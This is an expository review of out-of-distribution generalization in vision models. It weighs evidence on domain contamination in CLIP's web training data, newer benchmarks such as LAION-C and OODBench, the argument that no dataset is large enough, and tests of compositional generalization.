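The researchers acknowledged in the 2023 paper that sketches of other animals and objects had stayed in the training data. Removing every sketch would require a program that could recognise the style, and they doubted that anyone could draw the boundary cleanly. Several of them tried to draw it a year later. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Pictures that kept the fine texture of real surfaces counted as photographs, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm was ambiguous.

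They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these examples and set a confidence threshold high enough that about 98% of the accepted pictures were correct on a validation set. By this standard, at least 7.9% of LAION's pictures are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's. Even in the collection that the 2023 study had pruned for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the pictures, or about 12 million, were renditions.

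They also used the strict filter to build LAION-Natural, a training set of 57 million photographs. They compared it with a random LAION sample of the same size and with mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. The accuracies below are averages over test sets from which the same filter had removed pictures of the wrong style. These test sets include the ImageNet variants and DomainNet, a collection of pictures in styles such as clip art and quick drawings.

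| 57 million training pictures | Renditions among them (millions) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION sample | roughly 5 to 8 | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture | 13 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Mixture | 16 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The mixtures of photographs and renditions are the best comparison, because a random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures that the filter keeps out of LAION-Natural. In these mixtures, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

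The result for LAION-Natural may be slightly too high, since a filter that is right 98% of the time would let through about a million pictures of the wrong kind. On the other hand, the researchers did not control which objects appear in each collection. If web users draw some of the test classes more often than they photograph them, part of the loss comes from missing objects rather than missing styles.

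More photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million pictures. On most rendition sets, the photographs-only model was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on a random sample, at every size. They expect the same at larger scales, which is plausible, but OpenAI trained CLIP on seven times as many pictures as their largest training set, and developers have trained newer models on billions.

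CLIP learned something about drawings from photographs. The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding renditions improved that accuracy much more efficiently than adding photographs.

The two studies' measurements are compatible. In 2023, the researchers removed only sketches that were unusually close to a test picture, leaving millions of others. In 2024, they removed nearly all sketches. Together, the results suggest that to recognize a sketch of a teapot, CLIP needs to have seen plenty of sketches, but not necessarily a similar one of a teapot. Neither study directly tested how well a model can combine a familiar style with a familiar object.

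The interpretations do conflict. The 2023 paper credits CLIP with features that generalize across larger shifts, while the 2024 paper attributes CLIP's success on renditions largely to "domain contamination", meaning that the training data contains the style of the test. The 2024 paper has the stronger evidence on renditions, but its claim that training on web data merely creates an "illusion" of OOD generalization is too broad. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the CLIP model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data, so drawings cannot explain the advantage on those sets.

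### What OOD means for a web-trained model

ImageNet-R was out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet. But its images came largely from Flickr, so for a model trained on the whole web, it is closer to a held-out sample than to a new source. The handwritten digits on which CLIP did badly are a better candidate for an out-of-distribution test.

It is harder to tell whether the web data already contained images like those in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. Pruning LAION to match ImageNet's distance from ObjectNet barely changed CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet. This is the best evidence here that web training helps with pictures from a new source. But the web also contains many careless snapshots of household objects, and nobody in these studies trained CLIP without them. Removing them would require a program that recognises "an object in an odd position", which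 is much harder to define than a sketch.

A picture can count as OOD because it comes from a new source, because its style is absent from the training data, or because it has no close neighbours there. It can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Researchers can check the last two only if they have the training data, which most companies keep private. Two recent benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. One uses newly invented kinds of picture, and the other uses the scores of existing models.

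### LAION-C: distortions meant to be rare online

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces ImageNet-C's distortions with six stranger ones, because the originals are now common in web training data. The new distortions rebuild a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it in short vertical strokes, shift strips and colours sideways as in a faulty video signal, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches from other pictures, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the model has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool".

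The paper gives three reasons to think that LAION-C's images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C's are. A search of LAION easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. A standard measure of the distance between two image collections put LAION-C about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. Models also performed worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C.

Difficulty is poor evidence that a picture is unfamiliar, because a familiar kind of picture, such as a photograph taken in near darkness, can still be hard. The distance measure is better, but it relies on a CLIP model's own vectors and gives only an average for the whole collection. Photo mosaics and glitch effects are also established genres online, so some of the six distortions may be less unusual than others.

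Li and colleagues did not use a model to select the individual test pictures in LAION-C, so it avoids the main flaw of ImageNet-A. But they chose the distortions after testing a larger pool on current models, then raised the strength until either people or a ViT-B model performed no better than chance. The overall level of the scores therefore depends partly on these choices, and comparisons between models and people are more informative than the scores alone.

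The human scores come from 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick a class. The averages for the two groups of distortions are calculated from the paper's separate scores:

| | All six distortions (%) | Mosaic, strokes and glitches (%) | Shapes, patches and brightness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| EVA-02 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 57.8 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
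| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 51.1 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 | 22.5 | 17.2 |
| Best human | 55.2 | 64.0 | 46.5 |
| Average human | 47.0 | 55.1 | 38.8 |

Guessing would give about 6%. The best models beat the best human overall, which Li and colleagues call a paradigm shift, but the lead comes entirely from the right-hand column. The shapes and patches hide more than 60% of the object at the weakest setting and more than 90% at the strongest. The researchers think the models then rely on what remains of the background, so their success would come partly from spurious features. EVA models are also trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, so they are better prepared for a half-covered object than a student seeing one for the first time.

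Even so, the gap between ResNet-50 and the large pretrained models is too wide to dismiss. If the distortions are rare online, those models have gained some ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. They differ from ResNet-50 in size, design and training method as well as data, so the scores do not show that web data caused the gap.

The remaining drops in accuracy are also large. A CLIP model trained on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet got 99.8% on undistorted pictures of the 16 classes and 57% on distorted ones. After further training on 336,000 distorted pictures, it got 88% on the distorted ones. The distorted pictures contained enough information to recognise most of the objects, but the model could not fully use it until it was trained on the same distortions.

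GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are several generations behind OpenAI's and Google's current models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

### OODBench: objects that CLIP overlooks

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and used ordinary photographs of everyday scenes and city streets. It used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find objects that were in a picture but whose names got a low matching score or scored lower than another name. People then checked samples. Objects that both models missed went into the hard set, and objects that only one missed went into the easier set. The selected objects are typically inconspicuous or unusual in form. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a picture contains the object or whether it does not.

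| | Ordinary pairs of picture and object (%) | Easier OOD set (%) | Hard OOD set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

This selection has the same problem as ImageNet-A, since models' errors decide what goes into the test. Some of the tested models, such as LLaVA-NeXT, use a CLIP network to process pictures, so they may make the same errors as CLIP. Lin and colleagues checked for this by replacing one or both of the selecting models, which changed the scores of four tested models by at most 2.2 points. But the replacements also learned by matching pictures to text, so they could make the same errors too.

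The researchers' decision to use two selecting models adds to the bias. The tested models scored highest with one selecting model and lower with two, and most scored higher again with three or four. The researchers took the selection with the lowest scores as the closest match to what is truly out of distribution for these models, which assumes that the hardest selection is also the most unfamiliar.

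They also looked for direct evidence in training data. Many open models train on photographs from COCO, one of the collections behind the benchmark. The researchers applied their selection rule to COCO's training photographs and checked whether any text used to train the models mentioned the overlooked objects. For 49 of 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the objects in no more than 5% of cases. This shows that the training text rarely described the objects, but the models had still seen the photographs. The benchmark's own COCO pictures come from the same source, so they are in-distribution in the usual sense. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the evidence is the drop in accuracy itself, which makes the argument circular.

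OODBench is therefore better evidence that models overlook objects than that they fail under distribution shift. All ten models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4o's recall, the share of objects it finds, fell from 96% on ordinary pairs to 71% on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5% but did not help GPT-4o. A driving system that overlooks a half-hidden pedestrian has a serious fault even if its training data contained thousands of similar streets. If the captions for those images never mention the pedestrian, they provide little training signal for detecting one.

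## The argument that no dataset can be large enough to train or test vision

Yuille and Liu made the most general case against scale. They argued in 2018, and again in a 2020 revision, that there are too many possible scenes for any dataset to be large enough to train or test a network for all of them. Their argument rests on the fact that even the largest web collections, which hold billions of pictures, contain almost none of the pictures that somebody could take. The number of possible images matters much less for average accuracy than they supposed, but it matters a great deal for worst cases, because a random test is unlikely to find them.

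### Thirteen settings and 10³⁹ images

Before deep networks became successful, Efros (2011) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Big Data* that "we will never have enough data", because unfamiliar things are individually rare but common as a group. Yuille and Liu calculated how many images are possible. Suppose a graphics program draws a single object using 13 settings for the camera position, the lighting, the object's texture and so on. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. A person who sees 30 images a second sees about 10⁹ in a year, and would need 10³⁰ years to see them all. Scenes with several objects allow even more images, because the objects can stand anywhere and hide parts of one another.

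The other premise is that researchers train and test on random samples, which they assume are large enough to represent the source. Yuille and Liu held that no practical sample can represent a space of this size. They drew cautious conclusions about both training and testing. They thought it "highly unlikely" that networks in their current form could cope, but they called the failures seen so far early warning signs and expected networks to be part of any solution.

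One of their exhibits was a sofa in a computer-generated room, which an object detector trained on ImageNet had to find from 14 camera positions. The scores are average precision, and 1 is perfect:

| Camera direction | Elevation 0° | Elevation 30° | Elevation 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | – | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 135° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 180° | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| 225° | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
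| 270° | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Most of the failure occurred in the steep view from above, where the detector averaged 0.29, compared with 0.68 at 0° and 0.84 at 30°. Yuille and Liu suspected that the training photographs favoured certain viewpoints. If so, adding more pictures from above might fix most of the problem without collecting every combination of settings. The results from 270° don't fit this explanation, because from that side the detector did better at a steep angle than at a level one. The effect of elevation therefore depended on the side from which the sofa was viewed. The test used one sofa and one detector from 2015, so it can't show how common such interactions are.

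Yuille and Liu exempted some tasks from the argument, such as medical imaging. They expected networks to do extremely well there because the context varies little (the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum). In his slides *Vision as Bayesian Inference* (about 2020), Yuille kept the exemption for CT scans and reported that a network could detect pancreatic tumours almost as well as an expert radiologist. The exemption was probably too generous, because equipment varies considerably between hospitals even if anatomy varies little. On tissue slides, some classifiers with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals dropped to chance at a new one.

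### How many combinations training has to cover

The amount of training data needed depends on how many combinations a network must see before it can handle the rest. Each image shows one value of each setting. If each setting has 1,000 values, a thousand images can show them all, as long as every setting takes a new value in each image. Two settings have a million pairs of values, and an image shows only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least a million images. Covering every combination of *t* settings takes at least 1,000ᵗ images.

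Random images need more, because they repeat combinations. If all values are equally likely, the average number of combinations still missing after *n* images is about

C(13, t) × 1,000ᵗ × e^(−n/1,000ᵗ)

where C(13, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* settings out of 13. The last column below gives the *n* at which this falls to one.

| What the training images must show | Minimum number of images | Random images needed |
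|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| Every pair of values | 1 million | 18 million |
| Every combination of three values | 1 billion | 26 billion |
| Every combination of all 13 values | 10³⁹ | 9 × 10⁴⁰ |

A learner would need 10³⁹ images only if it had to see every combination of the 13 settings, which amounts to memorising pictures. A classifier that has learned to recognise a spout in any light and against any background needs far fewer.

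The minimum of 1,000 would still make a poor training set. Each background would appear with only one lighting and one camera angle, so a model could not separate their effects. If the class label counts as a further factor, each background would also appear with only one label, like the retailer's teapots on their wooden trays. Covering every pair of factor values is a sensible target because every background then appears with every label. This takes millions of images, which is easily achievable.

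The figure of 1,000 values per setting is also arbitrary. For a camera moving around an object, it means steps of about a third of a degree, which hardly change the picture. Five values per setting would give 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, images, which is fewer than the largest web collections contain. Yuille and Liu accepted that networks interpolate well between the patterns they have seen, and a network that interpolates does not need such small steps. But the 1.2 billion images would still cover only one object, and real scenes have far more than 13 settings.

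Learning theory does not make the number of possible images an obstacle either. Suppose a learner chooses among |H| possible classifiers and finds one that makes no errors on *n* random training images. A standard theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε on new images from the same source if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The formula depends on the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers, not on the number of possible images. AlexNet's 60 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, allow 2 to the power of 1.92 billion different networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1.3 billion. For an error rate of 10%, the theorem therefore requires about 13 billion images. This bound is very loose, since networks of this size learn a good deal from a million images, but it is still nearly 10²⁹ times smaller than 10³⁹.

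### Whether networks treat the settings separately

The training argument therefore depends on whether networks can learn features that separate one visual property from another. Yuille and Liu called this an open issue in the same paper. Answering the question requires experiments rather than counting.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, borrowed a measure of coverage from software engineering. If D_S is the training set, D_T the test set, and the superscript *t* marks the combinations of *t* values that appear in each, the share of test combinations that are new is

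|D_Tᵗ \ D_Sᵗ| / |D_Tᵗ|

They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each picture by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and where it falls on a map of 25 regions that a separate network had learned from the pictures. Then they separated the rotated pictures whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair.

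| Rotation | Accuracy, no new pairs (%) | Accuracy, at least one new pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 31 | 10 |
| 90° | 21 | 9 |

At every angle, the network did worse on pictures with a new pair, so it had not fully separated the factors. But accuracy on pictures without new pairs also fell, from 96% to 21%, because none of the four factors measures rotation directly. When Cody and colleagues left out the map regions, the only factor that depends much on rotation, coverage was no longer related to error. The usefulness of a coverage count depends on its list of factors, and nobody has a complete list for photographs.

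The sofa and digit examples come from small or old networks, so ObjectNet is a better test of what large ones can do. Its rooms, camera angles and rotations make 600 combinations for each class, or 67,800 for the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, and web users have little reason to photograph most of them. ResNet-152 scored 29% on these pictures. The largest Perception Encoder, an existing kind of neural network that Bolya and colleagues trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, scored 88%. On this test, the prediction that big datasets would not be big enough was too pessimistic.

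The result does not show that networks separate every factor. CLIP needed sketches in its training data to do well on sketches, and the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained needed a wider range of combinations, not just more images. A dataset's coverage is therefore more informative than its size.

Ordinary photo collections cover some camera settings very unevenly. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) looked up the settings for the 59% of COCO's training photographs that still had them. Nearly 90% of these photographs had very short exposures and a light sensitivity of ISO 800 or less. Within that range, four detectors trained on COCO scored about as well as their developers had reported, but outside it their scores fluctuated wildly. Tsotsos and colleagues warned that some of the fluctuation may come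 from the small number of test images with unusual settings, or from the objects in those images. Either way, there is a gap in coverage, and it involves only two settings. A few thousand photographs deliberately taken in poor light might fill it much sooner than more photographs with the same mix of settings would.

### Parts, rules and rendered animals

For the training problem, Yuille and Liu recommended compositional models, which represent a scene by explicit parts and rules for combining them. For example, a model that represents letters as strokes can recognise a letter half hidden behind a bar, and can attribute the missing stroke to the bar. The parts and rules are few enough to learn from limited data, but they can be combined to describe a vast number of scenes. In support, Yuille and Liu cited CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out programs. A compositional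 model did well on these, much better than deep networks. They admitted that such models are hard to learn, and that with few exceptions, such as faces and letters, nobody had a good mathematical description of how objects look.

Yuille's group later built the idea into a neural network. In the compositional networks that Yuille's slides describe, an ordinary network computes features at each position in the image. One model specifies which features a given object should produce there in each of several poses, and an outlier model describes what the object does *not* look like. At each position, the network uses whichever model fits better. If a tree hides a car's door, the outlier model fits better there, so the missing door counts less against the answer "car". The slides report that these networks classify partly hidden vehicles robustly, whereas ordinary networks trained on unobstructed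 objects cope badly with severe occlusion. This supports the remedy for the narrow problem the group designed it to solve. It does not show that scaling was futile, because the large gains on ImageNet's variants came from networks without such a model of parts.

The same group also used computer graphics to supply training images. They took a three-dimensional model of one horse and one tiger, marked the joints once on each, and rendered the animals in many poses, views, lights and textures. A network then had to find the joints in real photographs:

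| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| Rendered, with random textures | 25.33 |
| Rendered, with rotated and noisy copies | 60.84 |
| Rendered, plus real photographs without labels | 70.77 |
| Real photographs with labels | 78.98 |
| Rendered, plus real photographs with labels | 82.43 |

Rendering was useful because it made combinations easy to produce and required almost no labeling work. Rendered images did not replace photographs, and making the animals and backgrounds more realistic did not help. The best result came from combining the two kinds of image, which enlarged and diversified the dataset. This part of the remedy is therefore closer to scaling than to the alternative Yuille and Liu had in mind.

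### What a random test can establish

Yuille and Liu's conclusion about testing is weaker than their conclusion about training, at least for average accuracy. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter version of their paper in The Gradient, they wrote that average results on a finite dataset may not be meaningful if the dataset does not capture the complexity of the problem. But researchers can estimate a model's average error on a fixed source of images from a random sample, no matter how many images the source could produce.

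Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the images from some source. The chance that *n* random images show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a test without failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A flawless run on 10,000 images therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than 0.03% of images from that source, or about one in 3,300. The figure of 10³⁹ does not enter the calculation, just as an opinion poll of a continent needs no more respondents than a poll of a large city.

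For a limit of one failure in a million, the test needs about 3 million images if the model never fails, and 4.7 million if it fails once. Such a test is possible but laborious. The five people in Shankar and colleagues' study took a median of 26 seconds per image, so labelling 3 million images would take one person about eleven years of full-time work. The labels would also need an error rate well below one in a million, far lower than that of ImageNet's labels.

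The images must also be independent draws. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 3 million in 28 hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than 3 million independent tests. For a self-driving car, the number of different streets, days and weather conditions would be a better guide to *n* than the number of frames.

Finite tests have also been useful for comparing models. Hardt reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built one of these, ImageNot, from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible at the same size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same, although absolute accuracies did not carry over. A small fixed test can therefore be reliable for choosing between networks even when it poorly predicts how often the chosen one will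 fail in a new place.

### Rare cases and new sources

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on how often a model fails, but it doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose one road picture in a million contains a baby in the road, which is Yuille and Liu's example. A car that overlooks every such baby fails this way on only one picture in a million, so it could pass the test described above. Three million random pictures would contain three babies on average, but there is a 5% chance that they would contain none.

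The rule requires about 300 pictures of babies in roads, all handled correctly, to show that the car overlooks no more than 1% of babies. A random sample would need some 300 million road pictures to include that many. Staging or rendering the 300 scenes is much cheaper, if they resemble the real thing. The critics' advice is right here because random sampling is an inefficient way to study something rare, however many images are possible.

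The rule gives a weaker limit when the source of the images changes. If no kind of picture is more than *w* times as common in the new source as in the old one, failures can become at most *w* times as common, and the limit rises to 3w/n. After 10,000 images without a failure, a model moved to a source with w = 50 could fail on up to 1.5% of pictures. If the new source contains pictures that never occurred in the old one, such as slides with an unfamiliar stain, *w* is infinite and the test gives no limit. Because *w* is rarely known, the formula is of little practical use, but it shows that the trouble comes from the mismatch between the sources, not from the size of the image space.

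The size of the space does matter for the worst case. If a model fails on only a handful of images out of 10³⁹, a random test will almost certainly miss them, so Yuille and Liu proposed searching for failures instead.

### Searching for failures

The search is simplest when engineers already know what causes trouble. For example, programs that judge depth from two cameras have difficulty with shiny or textureless surfaces, so researchers can render scenes with more and more of each and see which program performs best. Yuille (2018) argued for such virtual worlds in a talk, *When Big Datasets are Not Enough*, and recalled that in the 1990s a paper could test its method on as few as five images.

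Most visual tasks have no short list of hazards, so Yuille, Liu and two colleagues built a program that looks for weak spots automatically, described in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (2019). They used 51,190 three-dimensional objects in 55 classes, such as caps, pianos and airplanes, and controlled 12 rendering settings, a set-up very close to the original thought experiment. Networks trained on ten random views of each object. The program, called the examiner, then controlled nine of the settings. For each class, it rendered the object that the network recognised best, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and used the result to choose the next views.

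| Network | Search method | Before the search (%) | After 300 rounds (%) | After 500 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimization | 60.1 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| ResNet-34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0 | 38.9 | 13.1 |
| ResNet-34 | Bayesian optimization | 64.2 | 48.1 | 45.6 |

(The figures are average probabilities for the correct class. Reinforcement learning gradually favours choices that lowered the probability before. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results and picks the most promising view.)

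The examiner can find real gaps. When the researchers left steep views out of the training images, it found both of the resulting weak regions, the views from above and from below. But a fall from 64% to 2% does not mean that the network fails on 98% of views. The networks were far from certain even on an average view, so there were many bad views to find. A person would also misidentify some of them, since a barrel and a bowl look much the same from below, and the paper has no human scores for comparison.

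The experiment is also relevant to training. ResNet-34's average probability after 200 rounds of reinforcement learning was 19% when it was trained on one view per object and 64% when it was trained on ten. Ten views are a tiny fraction of those that 12 settings can produce, so the network must have learned something that applied to views it had never seen. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, though, because the ten-view network made the same number of passes through ten times as many images.

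Software engineers also use covering arrays, which are short lists of tests in which every pair (or triple) of input values occurs at least once. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), studies of real software found that combinations of two to four inputs expose more than 90% of failures. If vision models behaved similarly, a modest number of tests could substitute for testing every combination.

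Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, provide a way to check this with altered photographs. They put 1,500 questions about photographs to four models that answer in words. They applied five kinds of damage to each photograph, such as blur or noise, and five kinds of typing or scanning error to each question, each at four strengths. Pairing every image change with every text change gave 400 joint tests per question. In one case, a model answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question contained misread characters, but "brown" when both happened together.

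Two of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. On questions where they passed all 40 tests of a single change, they failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests, but they failed at least one joint test on 26–29% of these questions. Both figures are relevant to Yuille and Liu's argument. Success on the separate changes predicted success on the average combination very well, so the models did not need to be tested on everything at once to estimate their average performance, but it did not guarantee success on every combination. The failures were also concentrated in a minority of questions, with at most about nine failures in 400 tests for a typical affected question. If they had been scattered at random at a rate of 0.6%, about nine in ten questions would have had at least one.

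The exact share of affected questions is uncertain. A language model graded the answers that did not match a reference exactly, and when Wan and Wang rechecked the most fragile failures, they confirmed 80–89% of them. About 90% of the failures recurred when the tests were repeated. The models are also small, and a blurred photograph with a misspelled question is very different from an unfamiliar arrangement of objects.

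With 25 tests per question, the covering arrays found 53–57% of the affected Qwen questions that the full set of 400 tests exposed, while starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%. The best method ordered the tests by how often *other* models had failed them on other images, and it found about 80%. An engineer who can run only a few tests would therefore do better to start from the known failures of similar models than to spread the tests evenly.

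## Unseen combinations, rare concepts and unusual poses

The experiments on LAION did not settle how well CLIP can recognise a sketch of an object that appeared in its training data only in photographs. Researchers have tested how models handle what their data barely covers by withholding chosen combinations from training, counting how often single concepts occur in web data, and rendering familiar objects in odd positions. Web-pretrained models generalise fairly well, though not completely, to new combinations of familiar concepts, and they do worse on concepts that are rare online. On unusual poses, the best vision networks of 2022 still made mistakes that people would probably avoid, but by 2024 one multimodal model (which takes both pictures and text) did almost as well as people.

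### Withholding objects from one style

For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. They started with ImageNet-Captions, Fang and colleagues' set of half a million captioned photographs, and added DomainNet pictures in five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. To withhold some combinations of class and style, they divided DomainNet's classes into two groups. If mugs are in the first group and teapots in the second, a model might train on photographs of both and on sketches of mugs, but never on sketches of teapots. They tested every model on sketches of classes in the second group, and the training sets were similar in size.

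| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the withheld classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of the first group | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside the test | 27.1 |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The four other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1 |
| The four other styles and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9 |
| The four other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3 |

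The best model that had never seen a sketch of a withheld class reached 36.9%, which is 70% of the way from the photographs-only score to the score with nothing withheld. Training on other styles that included the withheld classes, such as clip art of teapots, added 10.6 points, and sketches of unrelated objects added another 6.8.

Sketches of the first group did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a mug or a bowl, a model can learn that sketches are always mugs or bowls, and it can then give one of those answers for a sketched teapot. Sketches of classes that were not possible answers ruled out this shortcut, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. But these sketches came from a different collection with different classes, so the shortcut may not account for the whole difference.

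Nothing helped the models generalise to one style, quick drawings. They recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from the first group and 1.7% of those from the second. Neutral captions, which did not mention the style, made no difference. Quick drawings shared fewer activated neurons with other styles, and Kempf and colleagues concluded that a model can transfer an object to a new style only if it processes the two styles similarly. This evidence is a correlation, but it fits the results, because a model that processes quick drawings separately cannot apply to them what it learned about teapots from photographs.

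These training sets held between half a million and ten million pictures, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model trained on billions. They do help explain why CLIP had lost only about five points when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION pictures closest to the test sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP compensated by combining what it learned from sketches of other things with what it learned from photographs of the test objects.

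### Objects that never appeared together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, studied combinations that were missing from web data by chance. They searched two standard test sets of captioned photographs for those whose objects had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all in the same picture. In one of the two tasks, the model received a caption and had to rank the matching photograph among its top ten choices. Between 17% and 44% of the captions in this task described a new combination, depending on the training data.

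The models did about as well on the new combinations as on the familiar ones. In the reverse task, finding the caption for a photograph, they did slightly worse on new combinations. How often each object had occurred in training predicted success in both tasks. For a photograph with *n* objects that occurred f₁, f₂, … fₙ times, the researchers used the geometric mean

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

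If one object has 100 training pictures and another has a million, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000. Doubling either count raises the mean by the same factor, but this takes 100 new pictures for the rare object and a million for the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of collecting more pictures of everything.

The test is easier than it sounds, because a search for "a dog with an accordion" can succeed if the model finds the few accordions and ignores the dog. The combinations may also have appeared in training more often than the study counted, because it counted an object as present in a picture only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it. A picture of a dog beside an accordion captioned "my dog" would not count as a picture of both. The study covered only which objects are present, not whether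 CLIP can tell a red mug on a blue tray from a blue mug on a red tray. The researchers expected such cases to be less predictable.

### Whether networks separate colour from shape

Uselis and colleagues' experiments with artificial pictures also show how well networks separate one visual property from another, a question Yuille and Liu had left open. Each picture has two properties with *n* possible values each, and each value appears in only *k* combinations in the training data. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on at least one property usually fell steeply on new ones. For example, accuracy at naming a coloured digit fell by about 78%.

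The finding that more images do not help comes from a harsher version of the test, in which each value appeared in just one combination. With four times as many images, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations. But this version is close to impossible, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, the training labels do not determine whether "red" means the colour or the shape. The experiment shows that adding more ambiguous examples does not resolve the ambiguity, which is true for any learner.

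The experiments on variety are more informative. Below about 10% of the possible combinations, networks were no better than chance on new ones. Between 25% and 75%, they reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and above 75% they exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. As variety increased, the network's vectors also became more orderly. The vector for a picture came closer to a sum of one part for each property:

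u(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

If this holds exactly, a network can work out combinations it has never seen. Say the vector is (3, 1) for a red mug, (7, 1) for a blue mug and (3, 4) for a red bowl. Changing red to blue adds (4, 0), so a blue bowl must be at (7, 4). Uselis and colleagues proved that, in this ideal case, two combinations per value can be enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, a network could then work out all 100 combinations from 20.

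CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, partly have this structure. With only two combinations per value, the best of the pretrained models exceeded 90% on at least one property in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was reliable on everything. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues that, under standard training, a model can handle all new combinations only if it has this structure, meaning that its vectors are sums of parts and the parts for different properties are perpendicular. Among the pretrained models measured in the paper, those closer to this ideal did better on unseen combinations. So, to answer Yuille and Liu's question, large networks partly separate visual properties, and they separate some better than others.

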